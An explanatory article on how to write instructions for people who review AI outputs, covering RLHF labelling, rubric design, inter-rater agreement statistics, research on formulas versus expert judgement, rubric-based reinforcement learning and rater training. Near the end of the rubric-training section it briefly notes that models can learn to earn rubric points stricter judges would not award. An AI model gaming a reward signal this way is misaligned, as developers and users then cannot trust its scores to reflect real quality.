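# Specifying human reviewer judgement for AI oversight: rubrics, training and their limits

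## What reviewers of AI systems do and what their instructions contain

In human review of AI systems, people judge what those systems produce or do. A reviewer might rank two chatbot answers, mark a machine-written legal memo, approve a payment that a software agent wants to make, or check whether a company tested its product properly. Reviewers need instructions, but these are hard to write because developers often use human judges to assess qualities that resist definition. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who say that human feedback suits intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Turning such case-by-case judgement into written criteria or rules that someone else can apply is called codification, and people who run review projects disagree about how far it can go.

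Reviewing AI systems is now an industry. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes one of them, a woman with a background in news and social-media marketing, who transcribes videos and rates the quality of AI-generated ones. Other contractors help write the rubric Mercor uses to grade AI models on medicine, law, consulting and banking. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a reviewer uses to score an output.

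### Four kinds of reviewer

A labeller sees a prompt and several possible outputs and decides which are better, and these decisions become training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of about 40 contractors hired to label data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, rated quality from 1 to 7, and ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice.

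A grader sees a test task and the finished work, and decides whether the work passes or how it compares with other work. People cite the resulting scores when they argue about what AI can do. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations ranked unlabelled pieces of work from their own field, some by people and some by AI models, and wrote out their reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

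An overseer watches a system in use and decides whether to allow its output or action, sometimes because the law requires it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the costs of one version of this job. In their version, an expert asks a model for a piece of work, checks it, asks again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task alone if no attempt passes. The savings depend on the expert recognising unsatisfactory work.

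An auditor works outside the developer, with whatever documents, test results or access the developer allows, and decides whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. Few published studies examine auditors' own judgement. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* comes close. For that 2025 study, 16 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored reports on AI models, some issued at release and some later. Reading reports is a limited form of audit, but it also involves judging a document against a standard.

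One labeller's mistake has little effect among thousands of other labels, while an overseer's mistake can reach a customer directly. But if the instructions cause the labeller's mistake, every labeller who follows them makes it and the model learns it.

### How labels train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses labellers' verdicts to train a model in stages. Labellers rank outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings by scoring each output. If output A scores *d* points more than output B, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), so a gap of zero means even odds and a gap of two means about 88%. The original model then answers new prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards outputs that score well. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts with human rankings to train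 the reward model and another 31,000 without human labels for the reinforcement learning stage. The reward model therefore extends the labellers' judgement to answers that no labeller read. Because it is trained only on the verdicts, the guidelines affect the final model only through how labellers interpreted them. The same is true of some newer methods that skip the reward model and train directly on the preferences.

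### What a reviewer may have in hand

A reviewer's materials can include general guidelines, a rubric, decision rules, worked examples, gold labels and a way to escalate to someone more senior. The InstructGPT instructions combine several of these on a single page.

The guidelines require outputs to be helpful, truthful and harmless, and explain each term. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good output refutes the premise, and one that calls the matter unclear is misleading. The guidelines also contain something close to a decision rule, meaning an instruction that fixes the verdict once the reviewer has established certain facts. Truth and harmlessness usually outrank helpfulness, but the labeller should prefer the more helpful output if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the task does not seem to belong to a high-stakes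 domain such as medical or legal advice. The labeller must still judge what counts as "much" or "slightly", and whether the domain seems high-stakes. In borderline cases, labellers should consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The instructions end by telling them to use their best judgment.

Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but reversed the order of priorities for the final evaluation. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions faithfully could therefore rank the same two outputs in opposite orders.

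Rubrics break a reviewer's verdict into smaller ones. For *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 322 jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork and had experienced freelancers write 5 to 20 criteria for each. The freelancers labelled each criterion as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Graders then passed or failed the work on each criterion and added comments. HealthBench, a larger test of medical answers, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote, some adding points and some subtracting them, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). An AI judge (a language model that scores another system's output) applies these criteria.

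Other projects do not use rubrics. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, also tested AI on freelance work. They tried writing a rubric for each project but gave this up because work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. Instead, they asked evaluators for a holistic judgement of whether a reasonable client would accept the work as what they had commissioned, given the brief and a human professional's version for comparison. Evaluators had to justify their answer in writing, and took 11.4 minutes on average.

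Instructions can also limit what counts as evidence. In *LabInstruct* (2026), four raters checked AI-generated videos of laboratory procedures against a checklist. They could look at the source video to identify an object, but had to decide each item from the generated video alone, and could mark it "unjudgeable" if blur or an obstruction hid the relevant step. The labellers behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had more freedom and could consult search engines and other AI models under strict guidelines. The project discarded any pair they could not decide.

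Gold labels are verdicts that a project treats as correct when it trains reviewers, checks them or scores a model. The usual ways of producing them favour easy cases. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests when a chatbot should apply a user's remembered preferences, had three annotators judge each case from a guideline and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. The dropped cases included unusual formatting styles in formal messages, which some annotators might find readable and others improper. Dropping such cases makes the test cleaner, but a perfect score against the remaining labels is little evidence of how anyone would handle a case on which competent people disagree.

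When the instructions don't cover a case, a reviewer may be able to ask for help. OpenAI answered its labellers' questions in a shared chat room, and *LabInstruct* sent disagreements to an expert. Getting help can be slow. In Longreads, a screenwriter who did this work in early 2026 describes queuing on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

### Reliability, validity and kappa

A set of verdicts can be assessed for reliability, which is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same thing agree, and for validity, which is how far a judgement measures what it is supposed to measure. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of high reliability and low validity, in which annotators who define student engagement as raising a hand will agree almost perfectly but miss every quiet student who is paying attention.

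Raw agreement overstates reliability because two people who judge at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 outputs.

| | B calls it unsafe | B calls it safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calls it unsafe | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A calls it safe | 10 | 60 | 70 |
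| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 20 unsafe outputs and 60 safe ones out of 100, so observed agreement is 0.80. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates chance agreement from each reviewer's own totals. Each reviewer calls 30% of outputs unsafe, so by chance both would call an output unsafe 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the time and safe 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 of the time, for a total of 0.58. Kappa is the agreement above chance (0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22) divided by the most there could be (1 − 0.58 = 0.42), or about 0.52. This puts the reviewers roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, reports a kappa of 0.911 for an AI judge that agreed with human raters 96.2% of the time, against a chance level of 57.6%.

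Sources disagree on whether 0.52 is good enough. Thomas and colleagues find recommended minimums from 0.4 to 0.8, and a well-known scheme for observing classrooms certifies its observers at 0.6. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) calls for at least 0.80, on a related statistic, for scores that decide whether a system goes into use. Caban adds that verbal labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" come from behavioural science and have no special authority for AI.

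Kappa can be very low despite high agreement when nearly every case gets the same verdict. If one reviewer passes all 100 outputs and the other passes 95, they agree 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports such zeros for its two annotators and supplements kappa with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is more reliable on lopsided data. Raw agreement has the opposite problem, because it can make reviewers look more consistent than they are. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement on whether AI work was acceptable, but the best AI agent at the time passed only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each failed 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. If the agents had passed 40% of projects, chance agreement would have been only 52%, and 94.4% would have been much stronger evidence of consistent judgement.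 The study's comparisons of one AI's work with another's are more informative, since evaluators picked the same one of three options 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance.

Cohen's kappa assumes that the same two reviewers judge every item, which is rare in large projects. Krippendorff's alpha allows the reviewers to change from item to item. The volunteers who scored reports for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* reached an alpha of 0.75 on the release-time reports and 0.83 on the later ones. Many projects publish no chance-corrected agreement figure. Caban found none in 26 of a hand-picked set of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents.

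Reviewers can disagree even when they apply a written criterion. Physicians who marked HealthBench criteria as met or not met disagreed in 22.5% of cases, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026).

None of these statistics measures validity. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that labellers often have no settled preference and make up an answer on the spot. When they removed the labellers with the most inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. Random inconsistency would tend to cancel out across many labellers, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. However, judging whether the filtered verdicts are more valid requires a definition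 of a correct verdict, which many labelling tasks lack.

### What a labeller's verdict is for

Coyne distinguishes three accounts of the labeller's role. In the extension account, labellers stand in for the system's designers and judge as the designers would if they had the time. In the evidence account, labellers give the designers information they lack, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the authority account, labellers decide as representatives of the public, and the designers have reason to comply even when they disagree.

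Suppose three labellers consider whether an output is harmful, and two say yes. Designers who want an extension of their own judgement can look at the output and overrule all three at no cost. Designers who want evidence would be irrational to ignore the verdicts, though better evidence could outweigh them. If the labellers hold authority, a two-to-one vote may simply settle it. The choice affects the whole set-up:

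| Account | Whom to choose | An instruction that fits | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to match the designers | "Which best fits company policy?" | Error, to average out or correct |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | A sign that somebody is wrong |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Part of the finding |
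| Authority | A random, representative group | "As a representative of the community, how would you weigh" helpfulness against harm? | Expected, and in need of a fair way to settle it |

Coyne would choose the account to suit the question. The company decides a chatbot's tone, so the extension account is enough there. A question about a medication dose needs evidence from people with the relevant knowledge, and one about offensive song lyrics needs evidence about community standards. The authority account applies to whether a chatbot should take a stand on a political controversy.

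One objection to the authority account is that contractors answer to the company that pays them. Coyne grants that a single labeller has no authority over the company, but a representative group might if the company agrees to be bound by its decisions, much as governments set up agencies that operate at arm's length from them. OpenAI's InstructGPT team did not try to meet these demanding conditions. It stated that "we are aligning to our preferences" and chose labellers partly by how often they matched the researchers' own verdicts. This selection makes sense if labellers are meant to extend the researchers' judgement, but it undermines their authority as a group because it removes the people most likely to judge independently.

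Many instructions don't specify whose judgement labellers should apply. A labeller asked to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" is not told whether to apply company policy, public opinion or a personal view. Coyne suggests that different labellers then answer different questions, and that this may explain some of the low agreement in published work. This is plausible but still needs an experiment. Designers who want labellers to apply the designers' own judgement can reasonably try to write it down in detail, because they set the standard. But if they want the public to decide, a sufficiently detailed rubric replaces the public's judgement with their own.

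People who set up reviews take four broad positions on how to get sound verdicts. Some would write down criteria and decision rules, because they think these make verdicts consistent and open to checking. Others would train reviewers to a common standard through practice on shared cases with feedback. A third group would build up precedents, much as the common law does, so that past decisions and rules for interpreting them guide the next reviewer where the written instructions are unclear. A fourth group accepts that part of a skilled reviewer's judgement cannot be written down, so a project must choose reviewers it trusts and allow them discretion.

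## The case for written rubrics and decision rules

The best evidence for writing judgement down comes from psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared predictions experienced people made after reading a person's file (the clinical method) with predictions from a formula that combined facts from the same file (the statistical method). The formulas did better. Dawes recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that about ten years after his review, Meehl knew of only one study in which the experts had done better, and that another psychologist, Lewis Goldberg, disputed even that one.

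Later reviews agree. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that formulas almost always did at least as well as people. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The judges' experience made no difference, and clinicians did relatively worse when the file included an interview.

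A 10% edge is modest, and in many studies the two methods performed about equally well. But even then the formula is the better choice if it costs less to run and anyone can check the working. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further and argue that experts should sometimes hand their caseload to a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve". They add that discovering the formula takes some expertise.

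### Why simple rules do well

Dawes gives an example from the University of Oregon, where the psychology faculty rated 111 graduate students some time after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), although Dawes could make that comparison for just 23 students. A formula that combined test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.38 with the later ratings. Putting the same three measures on a common scale and weighting them equally gave a correlation of 0.48.

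Equal weights can do better than weights fitted to data, partly because fitted weights are unstable in small samples. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per fact before they improve on equal weights. The exact weights also matter less than most people expect. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80, so two people who disagree about which fact deserves double weight will mostly rank cases alike.

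People are still needed to choose which facts to use and to assess them in each case. In one study Dawes describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival. The doctors had identified the right features but lost the information when they combined them into a single rating. Dawes and a colleague concluded that good prediction consists of choosing the right facts and then adding them up.

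A rubric divides the work in the same way. Experts choose the criteria, a reviewer checks them one at a time, and arithmetic produces the verdict.

### Replacing a judge with the judge's own rule

A project that has no record of right answers but many past verdicts from its reviewers can use judgemental bootstrapping. An analyst lists the facts a judge had in each past case, finds the weights that best reproduce the judge's verdicts, and applies the resulting formula to new cases in the judge's place. Henry Wallace, later US Vice-President, suggested this kind of analysis in 1923 to study "what is on the corn judge's mind".

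A formula that imitates an expert's judgements can predict better than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, set out the conditions under which this happens and tested whether clinical decisions meet them. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic. For 26 of the 29, the formula that imitated the psychologist agreed better with the later diagnosis than the psychologist did.

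The usual explanation is that a judge has a sound policy but applies it unevenly, and the formula applies the same policy consistently. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue more broadly in their 2021 book *Noise* that unaided judgements of the same case vary between people and between occasions, and that this variation causes errors even when the average judgement is right.

Dawes tested the explanation by adding a comparison with random weights. For each of five prediction tasks, he and Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, making sure only that every fact counted in the right direction. The figures below are average correlations with the true outcome.

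| Task | Judges | Judges' own rules | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

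The judges' own rules did better than the judges every time, but random weights did about as well as those rules, and equal weights did better than both. So most of the gain seems to come from applying any sensible weights consistently, rather than from capturing an expert's special way of weighing things. This means rubric writers can get the weights somewhat wrong without much harm.

Dawes knew of one published exception, a 1976 study in which Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to pick which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of firms correctly, against 72% for the formulas that imitated them. Goldberg then reanalysed the data, correcting for some very lopsided financial ratios, and found that 72% of the formulas did better than the officers they imitated. A decision rule that used only the ratio of assets to liabilities was right for 80% of the firms.

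### The lens model and residual skill

The lens model, which grew out of work by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, makes it possible to calculate when a judge should do better than a rule. It requires two rules that use the same facts, one fitted to the judge's verdicts and one fitted to the real outcomes. The judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between verdicts and outcomes, is then:

accuracy = G·Rs·Re + C·√(1 − Rs²)·√(1 − Re²)

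- G is the correlation between the two rules' predictions. It is high if the judge weighs the facts much as they bear on the outcome.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the judge's own rule, and so measures consistency.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the rule fitted to them. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the listed facts.
- C is the correlation between what the two rules leave unexplained. It measures residual skill, the valid part of the judge's verdicts that the rule misses.

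Suppose a lawyer grades memos, and a rule based on citations and clarity predicts most of the grades. Sometimes the lawyer lowers a grade because of an omission that citations and clarity don't capture. If those memos also fail in practice more often than the rule for outcomes predicts, C is positive. If the lawyer's grades depart from the grading rule only because of mood, C is close to zero.

Replacing the judge with the judge's own rule makes Rs equal to 1, which removes the second half of the equation and leaves accuracy equal to G·Re. If G, Rs and Re are all 0.8 and C is 0.1, the first half of the equation is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 and the second is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the judge scores about 0.55. The rule scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. To match the rule, the judge would need 0.128 from residual skill, which requires a C of about 0.36 (0.128 / (0.6 × 0.6)). A more consistent judge,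 with Rs at 0.95 and everything else the same, would need a C of about 0.17.

These numbers are close to the averages in *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which draws on 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements. The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks. G averaged 0.81, Rs 0.80, Re 0.79 and C only 0.05. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and their own rules would have reached 0.64.

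The average for C probably understates residual skill, however, because Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in the many laboratory studies that did not report it. C was higher where one would expect more skill, averaging 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the facts themselves, against 0.03 when experimenters supplied them, and 0.17 for experts, against 0.03 for novices. With the experts' averages, the equation gives a break-even point of about 0.23, so an expert with somewhat more residual skill than average could do better than the rule. On average, though, the rules did better than the judges in every category Karelaia and Hogarth examined, including experts.

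Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, objected that earlier meta-analyses had not properly corrected for distortions due to study design. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, made those corrections and still found that the rules did better than the judges.

### How developers build and score an AI rubric

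HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, probably has the best-known rubric in AI evaluation. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians who had practised across 60 countries helped develop it. Its conversations fall under seven themes, each conversation has nearly ten criteria, and the scores cover five aspects of an answer's quality.

Breaking the score down this way can reveal faults that an average hides. Leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year but remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for missing information. But the smaller questions are not always easy to answer, as the physicians' 22.5% disagreement rate shows.

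*HealthBench* is one of several tests built this way, and a team at ByteDance gives a detailed account of the steps in *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks:

1. A practitioner writes a task from their own work, along with a reference answer.
2. An AI model drafts a rubric from the task and the reference answer.
3. An expert turns the draft into criteria, usually 15 to 40, each stating a single requirement that is plainly true or false of an answer.
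4. The expert labels each criterion essential, important or optional, and gives it a weight from 1 to 10.
5. A second expert in the field checks the facts, wording and weights, and sends faulty criteria back.
6. Senior experts spot-check about 30% of tasks.

The team also dropped tasks whose success depended on subjective preference, so the resulting rubrics provide little evidence about whether the method would work on those tasks.

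Once a judge has marked the criteria, the score is a weighted sum. A simple version is:

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because rapid correction is dangerous. A model could calculate 780 mEq correctly and recommend the whole amount without a warning.

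| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | No | 0 |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 4 | No | 0 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Notes that the base deficit calls for caution | 2 | No | 0 |
| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | Yes | −1 |

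The answer earns 10 of 22 possible points, or 0.45, even though it recommends five times the reference dose. A strict judge might also withhold the three points for the calculation, because the full wording of that criterion requires the answer to go on to the safer dose. The score would then be 0.32.

This is a bad result, but the rubric's defenders can point out that anyone can see what went wrong and fix it, which would not be possible if a physician had only given the answer 4 out of 10. Changing the penalty from −1 to −10 lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.05. A decision rule could fail any answer that recommends an unsafe dose, whatever else it gets right.

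Dawes's tolerance for rough weights applies only when strength on one criterion can reasonably make up for weakness on another, and a correct calculation cannot make up for an overdose. Experts do get such weights wrong. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. AI-simulated experts judged which criteria were essential, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain, but the check is easy enough to run before anyone uses a rubric.

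### Turning rubric scores into training

Developers can train a model with automatic checks when answers are plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics or code. Gunjal and colleagues wanted a similar signal for medicine and science, where a good answer has many parts. In their method, an AI model writes a rubric for each question, usually guided by a reference answer. The model in training then produces 16 answers, and an AI judge scores each against the rubric. Reinforcement learning uses these scores in place of a reward model's. If the rubric's only criterion is that the answer matches the known solution, the method is the same as training with automatic checks.

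To score an answer, the judge can either mark each criterion separately, with the marks combined in a fixed weighted sum, or read the whole rubric and give one overall rating from 1 to 10. For the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues reworded pitfalls as things to avoid, so an answer earned points for avoiding them.

On HealthBench, the best version achieved a relative gain of up to 31% over training on an AI judge's ratings without a rubric. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so part of this gain could come from learning to write the kind of answer rubrics reward. A 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, suggests the models also learned something more general.

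In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the AI judge used for its ratings | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

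The reference answer alone accounted for much of the improvement over plain ratings. Turning that answer into a rubric added about four points, and AI-written rubrics did about as well as those written by physicians. Experts still mattered, but they could contribute through a good reference answer instead of a list of criteria.

Other results resemble those of Dawes, in that choosing the right criteria mattered more than fine-tuning their weights. Removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important than others raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A single list of generic criteria, such as whether the answer was concise, also did worse than rubrics written for each question.

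But the judge's overall rating, made with the rubric in view, worked better than the fixed weighted sum. Dawes's studies would lead one to expect the opposite, since judges are supposed to be bad at adding up. The comparison used an AI judge and a rubric-based test, so it provides little direct evidence about human reviewers. Still, someone could accept the case for written criteria and leave the final weighing to a judge.

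Gunjal and colleagues presented the method in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and there are now many related methods. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compare it with 18 others. They class it with those that write one fixed rubric for each question. Some newer methods revise the criteria as the model improves, and others extend rubrics to AI agents, images and sound. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) describes a method that also uses the failed criteria to help the model refine its best attempts. This method did better than other training methods on 14 benchmarks. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues give the judge supporting material that the model in training never sees.

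Shan and Shao argue that rubrics make training easier to understand and control. A reward model trained on human rankings gives a score without reasons, while a rubric shows which criteria an answer failed, and developers can change those criteria. However, models can learn to earn points that stricter judges would not award, a problem that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines.

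### Cases without known outcomes

The obvious objection is that the psychologists studied cases unusually well suited to formulas. Their judges saw the same few kinds of facts about every case, and a grade, a diagnosis or a bankruptcy eventually showed who was right. A reviewer of AI outputs may see a tax question followed by a wedding speech, and nobody ever learns whether the speech was good. Without a known outcome, researchers can't fit a formula or show that it does better than the reviewer.

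Dawes argued that a decision rule can be useful even when the outcome it aims at cannot be measured. For example, a graduate school may want students who will flourish over a whole career, but it cannot define that precisely or measure it in time to be useful. It can still decide which facts point towards that goal and add them up with equal weights. If the admissions committee refuses to do this, it has the same facts and the same missing outcome, but combines the facts less consistently.

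A dispute over police ammunition in Denver in 1974 shows how this can work. The police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries. Both sides called ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the question of what a bullet should do from what each bullet does. Policymakers named three considerations: stopping an attacker from firing back, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones and found a bullet with more stopping power than the existing one and a lower risk of injury. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

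No later outcome proved that this was the best choice. Dawes also notes that only eight bullets were worth considering. For each of the others, there was a bullet that had at least as much stopping power, did no more harm, and was better on at least one of the two. Any sensible weighting would have led to one of the eight. The benefit came mostly from asking the right people the right questions, and a good rubric is also a way of doing this.

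The objection also oversimplifies the older studies. The Oregon faculty ratings, for instance, were themselves opinions. But Kaufmann and Wittmann found that fitted rules had a smaller advantage when the standard of success was subjective, and many AI reviews depend on subjective standards.

The objection about varied cases is harder to answer. Dawes found no study in which experts did better than formulas "when both are based on the same codable input variables", but a reviewer who reads an entire answer can notice something that nobody thought to list. Karelaia and Hogarth found that rules had less of an advantage when judges had to find the facts for themselves, as reviewers of long documents do. Writing a new rubric for each question, as the HealthBench physicians did, solves part of the problem, but even a tailored rubric can miss something an expert would notice.

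Dawes was wary of letting people override a formula whenever they noticed something it left out. If a graduate school admits a low-scoring applicant because of a special talent, it rejects a higher-scoring applicant who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. A reviewer who wants to raise an answer's score for a quality outside the rubric should therefore check the competing answers for that quality too.

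## The case for training and calibrating reviewers

Reviewers apply a rubric consistently only if they understand it in the same way. The HealthBench physicians often disagreed about the same written criterion. Better wording might prevent some of this disagreement, but a criterion such as "explains the main risk clearly" depends on what each reviewer has come to regard as clear. People who favour training conclude that a shared standard exists mostly in the reviewers' heads. They would build it through calibration, in which reviewers practise on the same cases and receive feedback.

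Davis (2014), who studied how examiners of spoken English become experts, draws on a theory that people judge a thing by comparing it with other examples, in front of them or in memory, rather than by applying an absolute rule. On this theory, a grader who has mostly read poor legal memos will overrate a mediocre one, however carefully the scale is worded. Training graders on the same memos at least gives them the same comparisons to start from.

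Untrained reviewers apply very different standards. In two large samples of workplace appraisals, raters' individual habits accounted for an average of 58% of the variation in scores. According to the guidelines in *The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, medical supervisors who watch the same trainee with the same patient also give different scores, whichever form they use, because they pay attention to different things and define competence differently.

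### Frame-of-reference training

The best-studied remedy is frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981. Earlier courses warned raters about common errors, such as marking everyone too generously (leniency) or letting one overall impression influence every separate score (halo), with inconsistent results. One weakness of such warnings is that raters who learn to avoid uniformly high marks will underrate people who really are good at everything. Frame-of-reference training instead teaches raters what level of performance deserves each score.

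*Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical training session in which trainees were preparing to rate videos of an executive meeting a subordinate.

1. The trainer hands out the rating scales and reads aloud the definition of each dimension, such as decisiveness or interpersonal sensitivity.
2. The trainer describes behaviour that would earn a high, middling or low score on each.
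3. Trainees watch a practice video in which the executive does some things well and others badly, and score it.
4. Everyone's scores go up on a whiteboard, and the group discusses them.
5. The trainer gives the target score for each dimension and explains the reasons for it.

The session takes about 45 minutes, after which trainees score new videos on their own. Reviewers of a chatbot's medical answers could be trained the same way. A trainer might define "handles emergencies" and show two answers to a user with chest pain, one that immediately tells the user to call an ambulance and one that only discusses heartburn. Trainees would then score a third answer that mentions the ambulance in its last line. They would probably disagree about the score, and the discussion would show them why.

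An earlier experiment that Gorman and colleagues describe suggests that trainees learn more than definitions. After training, their mental picture of good performance was closer to an expert's than untrained raters' was. This closeness helped predict their accuracy, even after the researchers controlled for the trainees' knowledge of the dimensions. This is fairly direct evidence that people can hold a standard without being able to recite it.

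### How well the training works

In *Rater training for performance appraisal*, Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) combined the early studies and looked at four outcomes: halo, leniency, rating accuracy (how close scores come to expert scores) and observational accuracy (how well raters notice and remember what happened). Frame-of-reference training improved rating accuracy by d = 0.83, where d is the difference between the trained and untrained averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones.

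*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies and found a smaller effect of d = 0.50, which would put the average trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained ones. The gain also depended on how researchers defined accuracy. It was among the largest for Borman's differential accuracy, which measures whether a rater puts people in the same order as the experts do on each dimension. A rater who marks everyone a point too low can still do well on this measure. Such consistent harshness is a serious problem when a grader must decide whether work passes, but it hardly matters when a labeller ranks chatbot answers.

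Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. Gorman and colleagues pooled data from 471 undergraduates who took part for course credit, most of whom had never rated anyone's performance. The researchers had also picked videos that showed good and bad behaviour clearly, and reviewers rarely need much help with such cases.

Some studies come closer to real work. Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, ran a randomised trial with 36 physical therapists who had never scored this kind of clinical skills exam. One group took two 90-minute online sessions, and the other studied only the rubric. The trained group's scores agreed better with the correct ones, both just after training and at a later check. The trial was small, but it tests the argument well because the comparison group also had the rubric. Similarly, in *Does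 Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, dog handlers got a written list of benchmarks for rating their search dogs, but the list was not enough for at least some of them.

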